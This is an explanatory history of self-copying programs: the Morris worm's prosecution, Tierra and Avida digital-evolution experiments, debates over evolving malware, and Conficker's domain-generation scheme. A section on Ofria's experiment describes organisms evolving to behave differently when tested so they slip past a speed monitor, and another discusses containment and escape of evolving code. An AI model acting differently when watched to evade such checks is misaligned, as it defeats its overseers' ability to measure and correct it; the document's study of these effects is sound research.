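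Federal prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. At trial he didn't deny writing and releasing the worm, but he said he hadn't meant to cause damage. A jury convicted him in January 1990. The law applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes losses of at least $1,000. On appeal, he argued that the government also had to prove that he intended the loss.

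The Second Circuit ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove Morris intended to cause damage. The 1984 version of the law had repeated its state-of-mind requirement before the part on damage. In 1986 Congress put the word "intentionally" only before the part on access, and the court decided that it applied only there. Morris also argued that he had only exceeded the access he had, since he was allowed to use several computers on the Internet. The court answered that he had used the flawed services for something unrelated to their purpose, and that the worm guessed passwords on computers where he had no account.

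The conviction doesn't settle whether Morris meant to cause the overload, because the court held that the government didn't need to prove that he did. In its summary of the facts, the court accepted that he wanted to demonstrate weak security and had underestimated how often copies would meet. The worm's check for existing copies supports this account, since it would have been pointless in a program meant to clog machines. But the exception to the check shows that he expected people to try to remove the worm and wanted it to survive.

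The judge did not send Morris to prison, but fined him $10,050 and ordered him to serve three years of probation at his own expense and do 400 hours of community service. Morris later earned a doctorate at Harvard and became a professor at MIT. Spafford wrote in 2003 that Morris's later conduct tended to support his claim of benign intentions, but that his full motive was still a mystery.

### What followed

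The meeting on 8 November produced 11 recommendations, beginning with a coordination centre where site managers could report problems and get solutions at any hour. The participants also wanted a way to check who had written a patch, since administrators had been installing code from strangers during the emergency. Nobody had set up the centre three weeks later, when an intruder broke into a machine on Milnet, the military part of the Internet, and officials cut its links to the ARPANET. After two days of confusion and rumour, DARPA (formerly ARPA) founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

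At first, CERT covered only the ARPANET and Milnet, and other networks were expected to form their own teams. Spafford also noted that CERT had recruited few volunteers from universities and industry, which had produced the solution to the worm. Firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic, spread in the following years. Orman traces them mostly to earlier worries and thinks that little of the work was a direct response to the Morris worm.

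By 2003 Spafford was much less hopeful than he had been after the incident. The worm had relied on misplaced trust between machines, on programs that didn't check the length of their input, and on unsafe default settings. All three were still common, and in some ways worse. Administrators still learned about new flaws from mailing lists and newspapers, often before CERT announced them. Courts had convicted fewer than a dozen people of crimes related to malicious software, although people had written tens of thousands of malicious programs.

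In 2003 Spafford also thought the Internet had become easier to infect. In 1988 most of the people running its machines had a background in computing, and the variety of operating systems had limited the worm to at most 10% of the machines. By 2003 far more machines ran the same software, and most of their owners had little training. Spafford had earlier advised against promoting incompatible systems as a defence, because it would make it harder for people to work together, whereas Eichin and Rochlis had argued in 1989 for more variety. He didn't return to that disagreement in 2003, but he counted the loss of variety as part of the problem.

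He concluded that computer professionals had either not learned the lessons of 1988 or not valued them, and that those lessons weren't new even then. He expected to be writing much the same paper in 2013 or 2018.

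## Tierra: self-copying programs that evolved parasites

In October 1989, almost a year after the Morris worm, Thomas Ray visited Los Alamos National Laboratory with a plan for self-copying programs that would mutate. Ray was an ecologist at the University of Delaware who had spent fifteen years studying tropical rain forests. He wanted the programs to compete for space in a computer's memory so that he could watch evolution happen.

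### Why Ray built it

Ray got the idea about ten years earlier, as a graduate student at Harvard. In *How I created life in a virtual universe* (Ray, 1993), he recalls that a man from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab was explaining the board game Go to him and mentioned that a computer program could copy itself. Ray thought at once that if the copies sometimes contained errors, the programs would evolve. But he knew nothing about how computers worked, and he did nothing with the idea until he bought a laptop in 1988. Soon afterwards he bought a debugger, a tool that shows what is in memory while a program runs. He was trying to get tenure then and had lost interest in the rain forest work he needed for it. According to Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, people at a graduate seminar in ecology practically laughed him out of the room.

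Ray also had a scientific reason. Biologists know only one example of life, the one on Earth, so they can't tell which of its features are general and which are accidents. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, proposed making a second example. Most existing simulations of evolution were unsuitable because the programmer decided what counted as success and the simulator copied whatever scored well. Ray wanted programs that copied themselves, so that success meant leaving more copies. Ray (1996), in *Tierra*, describes the ability to replicate as the only clearly defined measure of fitness he imposed, although he could also adjust the rules to favour short or long programs.

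### Containment

Ray first planned to run the programs on an isolated personal computer labeled "containment facility", with metal bars across the disk drive and serial port. That would have worked only as long as nobody copied anything off the machine, carelessly or on purpose. Levy thought an escaped population could be worse than the Morris worm, because attempts to remove the programs would act as natural selection and leave the ones that were hardest to remove.

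Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, two of the researchers Ray met at Los Alamos, suggested that he invent a computer, simulate it on a real one, and write his programs in the invented computer's language. Ray named the simulated computer Tierra, Spanish for "Earth". The real processor runs the Tierra program, which reads a digital organism's instructions one at a time, looks up what each one means, and changes its own block of memory to carry it out. The real processor never runs the organism directly. On a computer without Tierra, an organism would be a file of meaningless numbers, which Ray said would be no more dangerous than a word processor's text file.

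The experiment needed a simulated computer anyway, because an ordinary program usually fails if a random bit changes. Most of the Los Alamos group had warned Ray that mutation would give him nothing but junk. On a simulated computer, he could design a language that tolerated errors. Ray called the possible evolution of hard-to-remove viruses and worms the most urgent reason to use one. But he admitted that this reason might be moot, because programs written for real computers might be too fragile to evolve much. So it isn't clear how much danger Langton and Farmer's precaution averted, but it hardly hindered the experiment.

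Ray (1996) claimed that the arrangement provided "absolute security", which is a little too strong. The security depended on the Tierra program always treating organisms as data, and the Morris worm had got into computers partly because programs failed to check their input properly. The arrangement's great advantage was that nobody had to predict what the organisms would evolve into.

### How Tierra worked

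The organisms occupied a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which had room for 60,000 instructions. Tierra's language had 32 instructions, one for each combination of five bits, so a mutation always produced a valid instruction, though often a useless one.

Ordinary programs refer to places in memory by number. Ray instead borrowed an idea from the way molecules fit together. A jump instruction came with a short pattern, such as 0001, and Tierra searched nearby memory for the opposite pattern, 1110. The program then continued from the nearest match, which could be inside another organism.

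Ray wrote a single organism, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long. It located the patterns that marked its beginning and end, calculated its length from their positions, and requested a free block of memory of that size. It then copied itself into the block one instruction at a time and split off the copy with an instruction that gave it its own simulated processor. The first copy took 839 steps and each later one took 813. An organism could write only to its own block and the one it was filling, but it could read and run its neighbours' code.

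In Tierra, processor time was the equivalent of energy, and organisms took short turns using it. If all turns were the same length, short organisms had an advantage because they needed fewer steps to copy themselves. Ray could cancel this advantage by making each organism's turn proportional to its length.

Mutations were random bit flips. About every 10,000 steps, one bit flipped somewhere in the soup. Copying flipped another bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring contained a copying error. Instructions also misfired occasionally, for example by adding two instead of one.

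Without deaths, the soup would have filled up and stopped changing. Once the soup was 80% full, Tierra's "reaper" began removing organisms from the top of a queue, which new organisms joined at the bottom. Errors moved an organism up the queue, and completing certain difficult instructions moved it down, so the reaper mostly removed organisms that were old or faulty.

### The first parasites

Ray first ran Tierra on the night of 3 January 1990, on a laptop in his bedroom. He only wanted to test the simulator, and he expected to need years to get programs to evolve in it. The laptop ran 12 million steps an hour, fast enough for the ancestor's descendants to fill the soup with about 375 organisms in two minutes. A variant of 79 instructions then began to outnumber the ancestor, and shorter ones followed. Ray told Levy that he never had to write another creature.

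Then an organism of 45 instructions became common. Ray had thought an organism needed at least 60 or so to copy itself, and this one couldn't copy itself alone. Ray traced how a single changed bit can produce such an organism. The ancestor's copying code starts with the pattern 1100. If the third digit changes, the pattern becomes 1110, which marks the end of the organism. An ancestor with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, leaving out the copying code. When the offspring calls for copying code, Tierra finds the matching pattern in a neighbour, if there is one within about 200 to 400 instructions. The offspring's processor then runs the neighbour's code and makes a copy of the offspring.

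Ray called the 45-instruction organism a parasite. Unlike a computer virus, it didn't alter its host, and it used its own processor time. In the University of Delaware Messenger article *Digital Darwinism* (1992), Ray compared it to somebody reading a newspaper over your shoulder. It harmed hosts only by competing for space.

### One cycle of hosts and parasites

To study this competition without further evolution, Ray turned off mutation, made every organism breed true, and put the 45-instruction parasite in a soup with the ancestor. Every organism got turns of equal length on the processor, and the parasite multiplied faster because it had less code to copy. If the work is proportional to length, the parasite needed about 460 steps per copy, compared with the ancestor's 813. The soup was already full, so as the parasites increased, the reaper removed hosts to make room.

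After a while many parasites had no host within range. Their calls for copying code failed, and each failure counted as an error that moved the parasite up the reaper's queue. Parasites died faster than they reproduced. The hosts carried their own copying code, so they spread into the free space until most of the remaining parasites had a host nearby again. Then the parasites increased, and the cycle started over.

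Tierra's parasites displaced the hosts they depended on, so both populations kept rising and falling. Ecologists call this a Lotka–Volterra cycle and know it from predators and prey. Ray found that hosts and parasites could coexist indefinitely. In the epidemic model, by contrast, the number of machines is fixed and the infected share settles at one level.

Parasites also kept the soup more varied. Ray started one run with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest were left. When he repeated it with a parasite added, 16 lengths were left after 35 million steps, including the parasite's. He suggested that the parasite acted like a predator that keeps one species from crowding out the rest.

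### Resistance, takeover and cheats

When mutation was on, the hosts also changed, and some organisms of 79 instructions resisted parasites. Ray put a single 45-instruction parasite between two of them, and it multiplied a little and then died out. Ray (1993), in *Synthetic Life*, explains one kind of resistance. The ancestor and the early parasites measured themselves once and kept their position and length in the processor for all later copies. A resistant host's code did not keep those values, so a parasite that ran it could no longer find itself. The host measured itself again before every copy, which took extra steps.

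Some parasites got around this by also measuring themselves before every copy. Ray also found a 51-instruction parasite that could live on a resistant 79-instruction host. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven new instructions in place of one. He tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could invade.

Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took over the parasites' processors. One was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. After a parasite had used this host's code to copy itself once, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the host's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the host. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

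The survivors were close relatives with similar code, and they evolved into 61-instruction organisms, 24% shorter than the ancestor, that could reproduce only next to each other. Each one returned to its own beginning by jumping to a pattern at the end of its neighbour, which let it manage with fewer patterns. Then 27-instruction organisms appeared that sat between two of them, intercepted the jump, and made the processor copy the newcomer instead.

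Ray called the 61-instruction organisms social and the 27-instruction ones cheaters. These words are shorthand for which organism's code a processor was running and which organism it was copying, and nothing in the organisms corresponded to trust or deceit.

The organisms also became much faster at copying themselves. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports a 5.75-fold improvement within a few hours. The shortest organism had 22 instructions. In one long run, the organisms evolved loop unrolling, a programming technique that does more work on each pass through a repeated section so that less time goes to bookkeeping. Ray thought the code was messier than a human would normally write.

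Ray also tried to stop evolution by turning off mutation, but it continued because parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code between organisms. He suspected, but hadn't confirmed, that they couldn't distinguish live code from dead or half-finished code. He had lost one means of control, but the containment still worked because it didn't rely on the organisms staying the same.

### Long runs

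Over days of running, Tierra's automatic record keeper saved more than 29,000 different self-copying organisms of over 300 lengths. When Ray removed the advantage for short organisms, their lengths, counted in instructions, stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, depending on the run. Then, within one or two million steps, organisms of about 400 to 800 instructions took over.

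Two such populations later died out, shortly after their organisms had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray hadn't lowered the mutation rate as they grew. At his usual rates, an organism of 1,000 instructions would pick up between 0.4 and 1 copying errors per offspring, compared with less than 0.1 for the ancestor. He suggested that the organisms had "melted" because they had become too long to copy accurately.

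Biologists took more interest in Tierra than Ray's colleagues had at first, and Ray got tenure. Graham Bell of McGill University thought its output would help people who doubted that evolution by selection was logically possible.

### A reserve on the Internet

By 1995 Ray was working at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, and wanted to evolve far more complex organisms. He thought that on a single computer, nothing could beat a very short program that only copied itself quickly. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked the owners of thousands of computers to donate spare processor time, much as Shoch and Hupp had used idle machines at Xerox. The amount of spare time would vary with the hour and each user's habits. An organism that could sense this and move to a quiet machine might have an advantage, perhaps by migrating around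 the planet to stay where it was night.

Ray hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of complex animals more than half a billion years ago. People could then search the reserve for useful organisms and breed them into software, as farmers bred wild plants into crops. They would probably have to disable the software's ability to copy itself before giving it to customers.

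The proposal also argued that this would be safe. Organisms would still run only inside Tierra. They could move only if the Tierra program sent them, and that program didn't evolve and would connect only to other participating copies of itself. Ray compared it to a mail program. He wrote that people are beyond control and sometimes malicious, but their mail messages cause no problems on the network because they are just data.

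This was an unfortunate example, since the Morris worm had spread partly through a flaw in a mail program six years earlier. Messages are harmless only if the software handling them has no such flaw. Ray did arrange for an outside review, and Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to do it.

Ray was less certain about traffic, because nobody knew how much the organisms would send. He promised to set a hard limit on how much each one could send and to monitor the total. If that wasn't enough, he would penalise organisms for using the network, so that selection would favour those that used it less.

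### What the network runs achieved

Ray's team began network tests in 1996. At first, more than 90% of the organisms that tried to move were lost, even between machines at ATR, and the survivors soon evolved to stop moving. The team fixed the losses and added a periodic "apocalypse" that killed everything on one machine, so that only organisms arriving from elsewhere could repopulate it.

From late 1996, the Tierra team ran the program on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States, Belgium, England and Switzerland. In the first run, in November, only its low priority kept it out of users' way. Two users asked the team to remove it, probably because they noticed that their processors were always busy. For the December run, the team made Tierra sleep for twenty minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse. Under the proposal, owners could stop Tierra at any time, which would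 kill the organisms on that machine.

On 14 February 1997 somebody complained that Tierra was congesting a network, and the team went back to testing inside ATR. Mutants were requesting information about other machines far too often, and a bug had left some machines running random code that sent a flood of requests. The team removed the instruction responsible, but a test in August showed that even normal traffic was too heavy. At some well-connected sites, Tierra accounted for up to half of all traffic in and out. The problems the team recorded came from organisms that were still contained but shared a network with other people.

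The ancestor for these evolutionary runs had ten threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side. Two copied the organism, and the other eight compared machines and chose one for the offspring. For about a year, selection kept eliminating the eight sensing threads because organisms that picked a machine at random did better. Bugs had made much of the sensing data unreliable. In November 1997, after the team had fixed several of the bugs, the sensing threads survived a long run for the first time, on sixty machines at ATR.

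In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray later reported that the sensing threads had split into two groups with different tasks, giving the organism three kinds of thread instead of two. He compared this to cells specialising in an animal's body and called it the first sign that network Tierra could produce the sort of complexity he wanted. It was a small step towards a Cambrian explosion, and the largest tests had used only about 150 machines.

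### Why the novelty levelled off

Ray's definition of life required open-ended evolution as well as self-copying, and in 1991 he described Tierra as having both. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* argues that Tierra's organisms don't meet his definition. Some of its evidence comes from Evita, a similar system in which organisms improved for a while and then stopped. *Creativity in Evolution* allows that successful new organisms may keep appearing in some systems of this type, but says these systems produce fairly restricted kinds of innovation.

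Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports a run of Tierra itself in which neither short nor long organisms had a built-in advantage. The organisms got longer but no more complex. This is more direct evidence than the results from Evita, though it comes from one run. It also suggests caution about Ray's most spectacular case of growth, in which organisms passed 23,000 instructions in a run that favoured large ones. Standish pointed out that growing complexity and open-ended evolution aren't obviously the same, so part of the disagreement is about what would count as success.

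Ray accepted most of the criticism. He wrote that after a long period of rich evolution, Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". He thought one could argue that the community of organisms became more complex before then, but individual organisms generally didn't. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, he offered two possible explanations: digital evolution hadn't yet had enough time and space, or computers might be a poorer medium for evolution than chemistry and never support anything as rich.

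Ray used the network runs to look for conditions that would produce more complexity, but they didn't settle how far digital evolution could go. Even after the third kind of thread appeared, he wrote that digital evolution's potential might be within a few orders of magnitude of biological evolution's, or ten orders of magnitude below it, and that there was no evidence yet for either.

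## Avida: evolution under an experimenter's control

Chris Adami, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), began working with Tierra in 1992. He wanted self-copying programs to evolve the answer to a problem he had set, such as adding two numbers, without prescribing a method. He monitored the numbers each organism took in and put out, and if an output was the sum of two inputs, he gave the organism extra processor time. If the bonus exceeded the time spent on the calculation, the organism had some left over for copying itself. This worked for simple tasks, but Adami found Tierra limiting as an experimental tool. In the summer of 1993, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined him to write a new system. Ofria and Wilke recount this history in *Avida*, a guide to the software.

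### How Avida differs from Tierra

An earlier failure shows why the layout of memory matters. In 1990 Steen Rasmussen built Core World, in which programs copied themselves around a shared memory and the copy instruction sometimes made errors. The programs soon began copying code into each other, until none could reproduce properly. Tierra restricted where organisms could write, but its parasites could still run their neighbours' code. Avida gives every organism its own simulated computer, with a separate processor and memory. When the processor reaches the end of the organism's program, it returns to the beginning instead of continuing into another organism's. Parasites were added later. CSIC's *Avida*, a page from Spain's national research council, describes a version for studying how hosts and parasites evolve together.

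Avida's organisms live on a grid whose opposite edges join. A new organism replaces a neighbour, which in the first version was always the oldest one nearby. Tierra's reaper worked through a single queue for the whole soup, so a faster copier could displace organisms anywhere. In Avida a successful variant has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, which leaves the others time to change.

Adami and Brown, in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, looked for this effect in the lifespans of genotypes (distinct versions of the program). They collected 184,767 genotypes from Tierra and 121,703 from Avida. Long-lived ones were relatively more common in Avida, which they took as a sign of greater diversity. The comparison is rough because the two systems measured time differently and used different rules for which genotypes to count.

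Adami and Brown also repeated the addition task. The average organism received 30 units of processor time per turn. An organism earned 7 more for each number it read or wrote (up to three of each), 30 for repeating a number it had read, and 100 for a correct sum. Bonuses did not raise the average, so one organism's gain reduced the others' share. When mutations were very rare, many runs ended before addition had evolved. When they were too frequent, the organisms could no longer copy themselves accurately enough to survive. Populations of 1,600 evolved addition over a wider range of mutation rates than populations of 400.

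*Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* explains that Avida's organisms adapt both to the need to copy themselves and to conditions the researcher sets.

### What its builders wanted to learn

Like Ray, Avida's builders wanted a second example of evolution to compare with life on Earth. They also wanted to run experiments that biologists can't run on living creatures. Ofria and Wilke mention one that reversed every mutation that didn't affect fitness but left the helpful and harmful ones in place. Speed was another attraction, since a desktop computer of the time could take 10,000 organisms through 20,000 generations in a day, whereas a similar experiment with bacteria had taken more than ten years.

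Richard Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, ran that experiment. He had been breeding twelve colonies of *E. coli* since 1988 to see how they would change. Adami sent him a copy of Avida. According to the science magazine Discover (2005), Lenski installed it on a Friday and by Monday was tempted to close his laboratory and work only on Avida. He kept the bacteria and also set up digital versions of his colonies.

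Avida had the same kind of containment as Tierra, and its programs could not survive outside it. "They may be nasty predators from Mars, but they'd drop dead here," Lenski told the magazine.

### How a complex function evolved

Darwin thought that complicated organs such as the eye had evolved through simpler stages, each useful in some way. Most of those stages are extinct. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested the idea in Avida, where they could record every stage.

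Their equivalent of the eye was a logic function called EQU, for "equals". It compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. With the shorter strings 1100 and 1010, the output would be 1001. Avida's language had only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the numbers around, and the shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions. A program earned nothing for an output with even one wrong bit.

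Each population began with 3,600 copies of an organism that could reproduce but couldn't perform any logic function. Of its 50 instructions, 35 were filler. Copying errors produced about one mutation for every four or five offspring. The team rewarded nine functions according to their difficulty. The two easiest each doubled an organism's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine would get 2²⁵ (more than 33 million) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

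After 100,000 rounds, or nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU. The team then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, even though they tried more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the first set. They tried more because their organisms tended to stay short and reproduce faster.

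The team tested whether EQU depended on any particular simpler function. They withheld the reward for one or two of the eight, in all 36 possible combinations, and ran ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). The rate was 46% when every function earned a reward, and the difference could be due to chance. So EQU needed some useful intermediate stages, but no particular one or pair of them.

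The team also followed one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared the 111th time an offspring differed from its parent. Of those 111 changes, 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The change just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had that version of the program. But when the researchers reversed that harmful mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. The organism used 35 of its 60 instructions for EQU, and 22 of these also served simpler functions.

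Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that could be built from other useful ones. They answered that Darwin's theory requires this, because it predicts complex features where there are useful steps on the way. The EQU-only runs show what happens without those steps. Their answer seems right to me as far as the theory goes, but the experiment can't show how often such steps exist outside Avida, since the researchers supplied them.

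The environment also made a large difference. Ofria later repeated the experiment with a limited supply of numbers for the organisms to process, which allowed several types to coexist. Discover reports that every population then evolved EQU and took about a fifth as long as before.

### Survival of the flattest

In a 2001 study, Wilke, Adami, Ofria, Lenski and Jia Lan Wang found that a program that copies itself faster than its rivals does not always replace them. They named this exception "survival of the flattest". Caltech explained the name with a landscape in which height represents copying speed. A program on a high, narrow peak copies fast, but most mutations make its offspring much slower. A program on a lower, flatter hill copies more slowly, but its mutated offspring are nearly as fast as it is.

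The researchers bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors under the same conditions, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. As the rate rose, the slower copier became the winner in all 12.

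Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a fast program makes 150 copies in the time a slow one makes 100. When mutations are rare, they ruin 10% of the fast program's copies and 3% of the slow one's, so the fast program leads by 135 intact copies to 97. If mutations become about six and a half times as frequent, they ruin about 50% and 18%, and the slow program leads by 82 to 75.

Wilke and Adami (2003) describe this as selection acting on a whole group of related mutants instead of on single organisms. A population's average fitness can therefore rise while its members become slower. The study shows that the fastest copier doesn't always last, but not how often this happens, because the researchers used only pairs in which a large difference in speed had already appeared.

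### The organisms that stopped copying when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Ofria co-authored, describes a stranger result from his research on how organisms cope with high mutation rates. An organism can do better by performing tasks that earn it processor time, or by becoming less vulnerable to mutations. Ofria wanted to study only the second, so he tried to prevent any improvement in copying speed.

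Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused the run, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the system returned it to the population. Copying speeds stayed level at first, as he expected, but then they started to rise.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. They appeared not to reproduce in the test, so the system let them through. Back in the main population, they copied faster than their ancestors.

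Selection can produce this without any organism having a goal or any information about what the test is for. Suppose a random mutation makes an organism stop copying when it receives the test's input numbers. It scores zero and survives the test. In the main population the inputs vary, so it rarely receives those numbers and copies about as well as before. If a descendant then gets a mutation that speeds up its copying, it also scores zero and survives. If an ordinary organism gets the same mutation, its faster copying shows up in the test and the system deletes the organism, so the fast organisms that remain are the ones that carry the stopping code.

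Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but speeds kept rising. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that earned extra processor time. If an organism performed such a task half the time, it had a 50% chance of getting through the test without doing it. The system tested only new mutants, so exact copies of a survivor didn't have to pass the test.

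Ofria finally succeeded when he stopped relying on a separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and, while the experiment was running, removed any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer survive by behaving differently in the test, because the speed that would have helped it spread also got it removed.

The organisms in this episode were short programs whose behaviour depended on their inputs, so they deceived only in a metaphorical sense. People often retell the episode as one about deception, and Ofria encouraged that reading when he told Discover that the organisms had said, "Let's play dead."

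The evidence is also thinner than for the other two experiments. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for publication. This one is a first-hand account of something that went wrong on the way to another result, and it doesn't give the number of runs, the copying rates or the organisms' code. The 2005 version differs a little. In it, the organisms "stopped processing numbers" during the test, which would have hidden their extra speed but needn't have stopped them copying. I don't think this casts much doubt on the main point, but it makes the exact mechanism uncertain.

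In another story from the collection, researchers wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but they presented the two in strict alternation. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem. Lehman and colleagues think that selecting for something other than what the researcher intended is probably the most common surprise in the field.

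On a small scale, Ofria's test had the effect that Levy had feared attempts to remove escaped organisms would have. But Ofria's organisms couldn't escape, and he could inspect every instruction in them.

### Are computer viruses alive?

According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, computer viruses directly inspired research on digital organisms. Spafford considered whether the viruses themselves were a form of life by checking them against nine properties that researchers had associated with living things. He found that viruses had some of these properties, at least superficially. A virus contains a description of itself, copies itself and alters its surroundings.

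He was less impressed on a closer look. He argued that the computer does the copying and the virus is only the blueprint. He also argued that a virus has no metabolism, because the computer would use as much energy running a game. And you can take a virus apart and put it back together in working order, which you can't do with an animal. He concluded that computer viruses aren't alive, and that no refinement would make them alive unless people drastically changed what they mean by "life".

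Some of these arguments apply to more than computer viruses. Avida's organisms also depend on a computer for copying and energy, and a biological virus uses the machinery of a cell. Spafford accepted that people could adjust the definition of life to include computer viruses or exclude them. It is easier to tell whether a virus evolves than whether it is alive, and its evolution matters more to anyone trying to remove it.

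### Do they evolve?

Evolution needs copying, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in how well the variants reproduce. Viruses and worms copy themselves, and anti-virus software removes some more readily than others, but they mostly lack useful variation that arises without a programmer.

Spafford knew of many families of related viruses, some with more than a dozen variants. The differences seemed to come from programmers who wanted to avoid anti-virus software or do a different kind of damage. Even polymorphic viruses, which change their appearance with each copy, changed only in the way a person had designed, and their behaviour stayed the same. He also mentioned two strains of a Macintosh virus that could combine into something unlike either "parent", but the results usually couldn't reproduce.

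Seventeen years later, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) agreed with him about the facts in *Darwin Inside the Machines*. Adami had long worked with Avida, and Péter Ször worked for the anti-virus company Symantec. Attackers had created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007 alone, and as far as the three researchers knew, people had engineered all of them. New versions looked different but did the same things, so a defence that recognised the behaviour would work against every version.

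Malware doesn't evolve as Avida's organisms do, for two main reasons. Ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly, whereas Avida introduces errors on purpose. Ordinary programs are also fragile, which is one reason Ray gave Tierra its own language. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that ordinary PC code can tolerate a fraction of a percent of changes, compared with several to tens of percent for languages designed for digital organisms. If one change in 200 leaves a program working, its chance of surviving three in a row is one in 8 million, compared with one in 125 if one change in five leaves it working.

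Accidents occasionally produce a new variant. A damaged copy of CIH, a Windows virus, could still reproduce, but most scanners missed it because the damage was in a nonessential part of its code. A fault in Microsoft Word corrupted viruses stored in documents and created thousands of variants, some of which kept working. This is a kind of variation and selection, since a copy that scanners miss is likely to leave more copies. But these viruses gained no new abilities, and Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of no malware that had evolved new abilities by design.

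The two papers disagree about what might happen in future. Spafford thought an evolving virus would have trouble spreading because it would have to be enormous, probably bigger than the operating system it ran on. Iliopoulos and colleagues considered the idea fairly simple and warned that defenders should prepare for it. They argued that viruses reproduce so quickly that they could go through tens of thousands of generations in weeks. Ofria also expected harmful viruses to evolve eventually.

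Speed alone wouldn't be enough. The populations rewarded only for EQU went through more genotypes than the others but never evolved it, because no intermediate steps were useful. Iliopoulos and colleagues proposed a theoretical solution to the problem of fragile code, but the only attempts at self-evolving malware they reported had failed. They also conceded that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology. Selection would favour whatever left more copies, which might not be what the virus's author wanted.

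People also talk about malware evolving in a looser sense. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares 25 years of change in malicious software to the way one community of plants and animals gives way to another. The comparison can help describe which kinds of program flourish and when, and it is compatible with Spafford's view that programmers supply the changes. If programmers stop, existing copies may keep spreading, but they are unlikely to acquire a way around the next patch.

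## Conficker: cut off from its operators, still infecting machines years later

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released an emergency patch for a Windows flaw that could let a worm spread without anyone opening a file. Four weeks later, somebody released Conficker, a worm that used the flaw. SRI had been detecting about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to get into its monitoring system, close to the normal level. The number began to rise at 6 p.m. on 20 November and had reached 115,000 an hour by 9 a.m. the next day. These figures come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for.

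Conficker initially spread to Windows computers that lacked a security patch. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. By then the worm's creators had released a second version, Conficker B, which also spread through USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords. Some people saved their files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer, then reinfected it when they plugged the drive back in. Conficker infected computers in the British, French and German militaries.

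Conficker also hindered its own removal by turning off Windows updates and popular anti-virus products and blocking access to security companies' websites. In January 2009, Microsoft released a tool that removed the early versions, but it came as an update, so it didn't reach people who couldn't or didn't update.

### A new list of addresses every day

Operators of earlier botnets usually relied on a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders could block. Conficker's authors instead gave each copy a formula that produced 250 random-looking names a day. An infected machine tried the names every three hours. The authors could calculate the list in advance, register one of the names and leave new instructions there.

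Researchers soon worked out the formula, so they could calculate the lists too. Microsoft (2009) pointed out that companies could also use the lists to find their own infected machines, by checking network logs for attempts to reach the listed domain names.

Defenders had to block every name every day, because Conficker's authors needed only one open name to reach infected machines. Suppose defenders block 9,999 names out of every 10,000. With 250 names a day, they miss at least one on about 2.5% of days, or nine days a year. With 50,000 names a day, which the worm later used, they miss five on an average day and block them all on fewer than 1% of days. But each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single open name would have reached only about 1% of the machines that day.

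Holding Conficker's domain names did not give the defenders control of the botnet, because its developers had used encryption to stop anyone who registered a name from hijacking it. A sinkhole could record connections from infected machines, but the defenders had no easy way to reply with a command to remove the worm. Police later sent such a command to machines infected with PlugX, another abandoned worm.

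### The contest of early 2009

Defenders had tried this approach once before, in late 2008, when the security firm FireEye registered the domain names that a spam botnet called Srizbi was going to use. FireEye couldn't afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the criminals regained control of the botnet.

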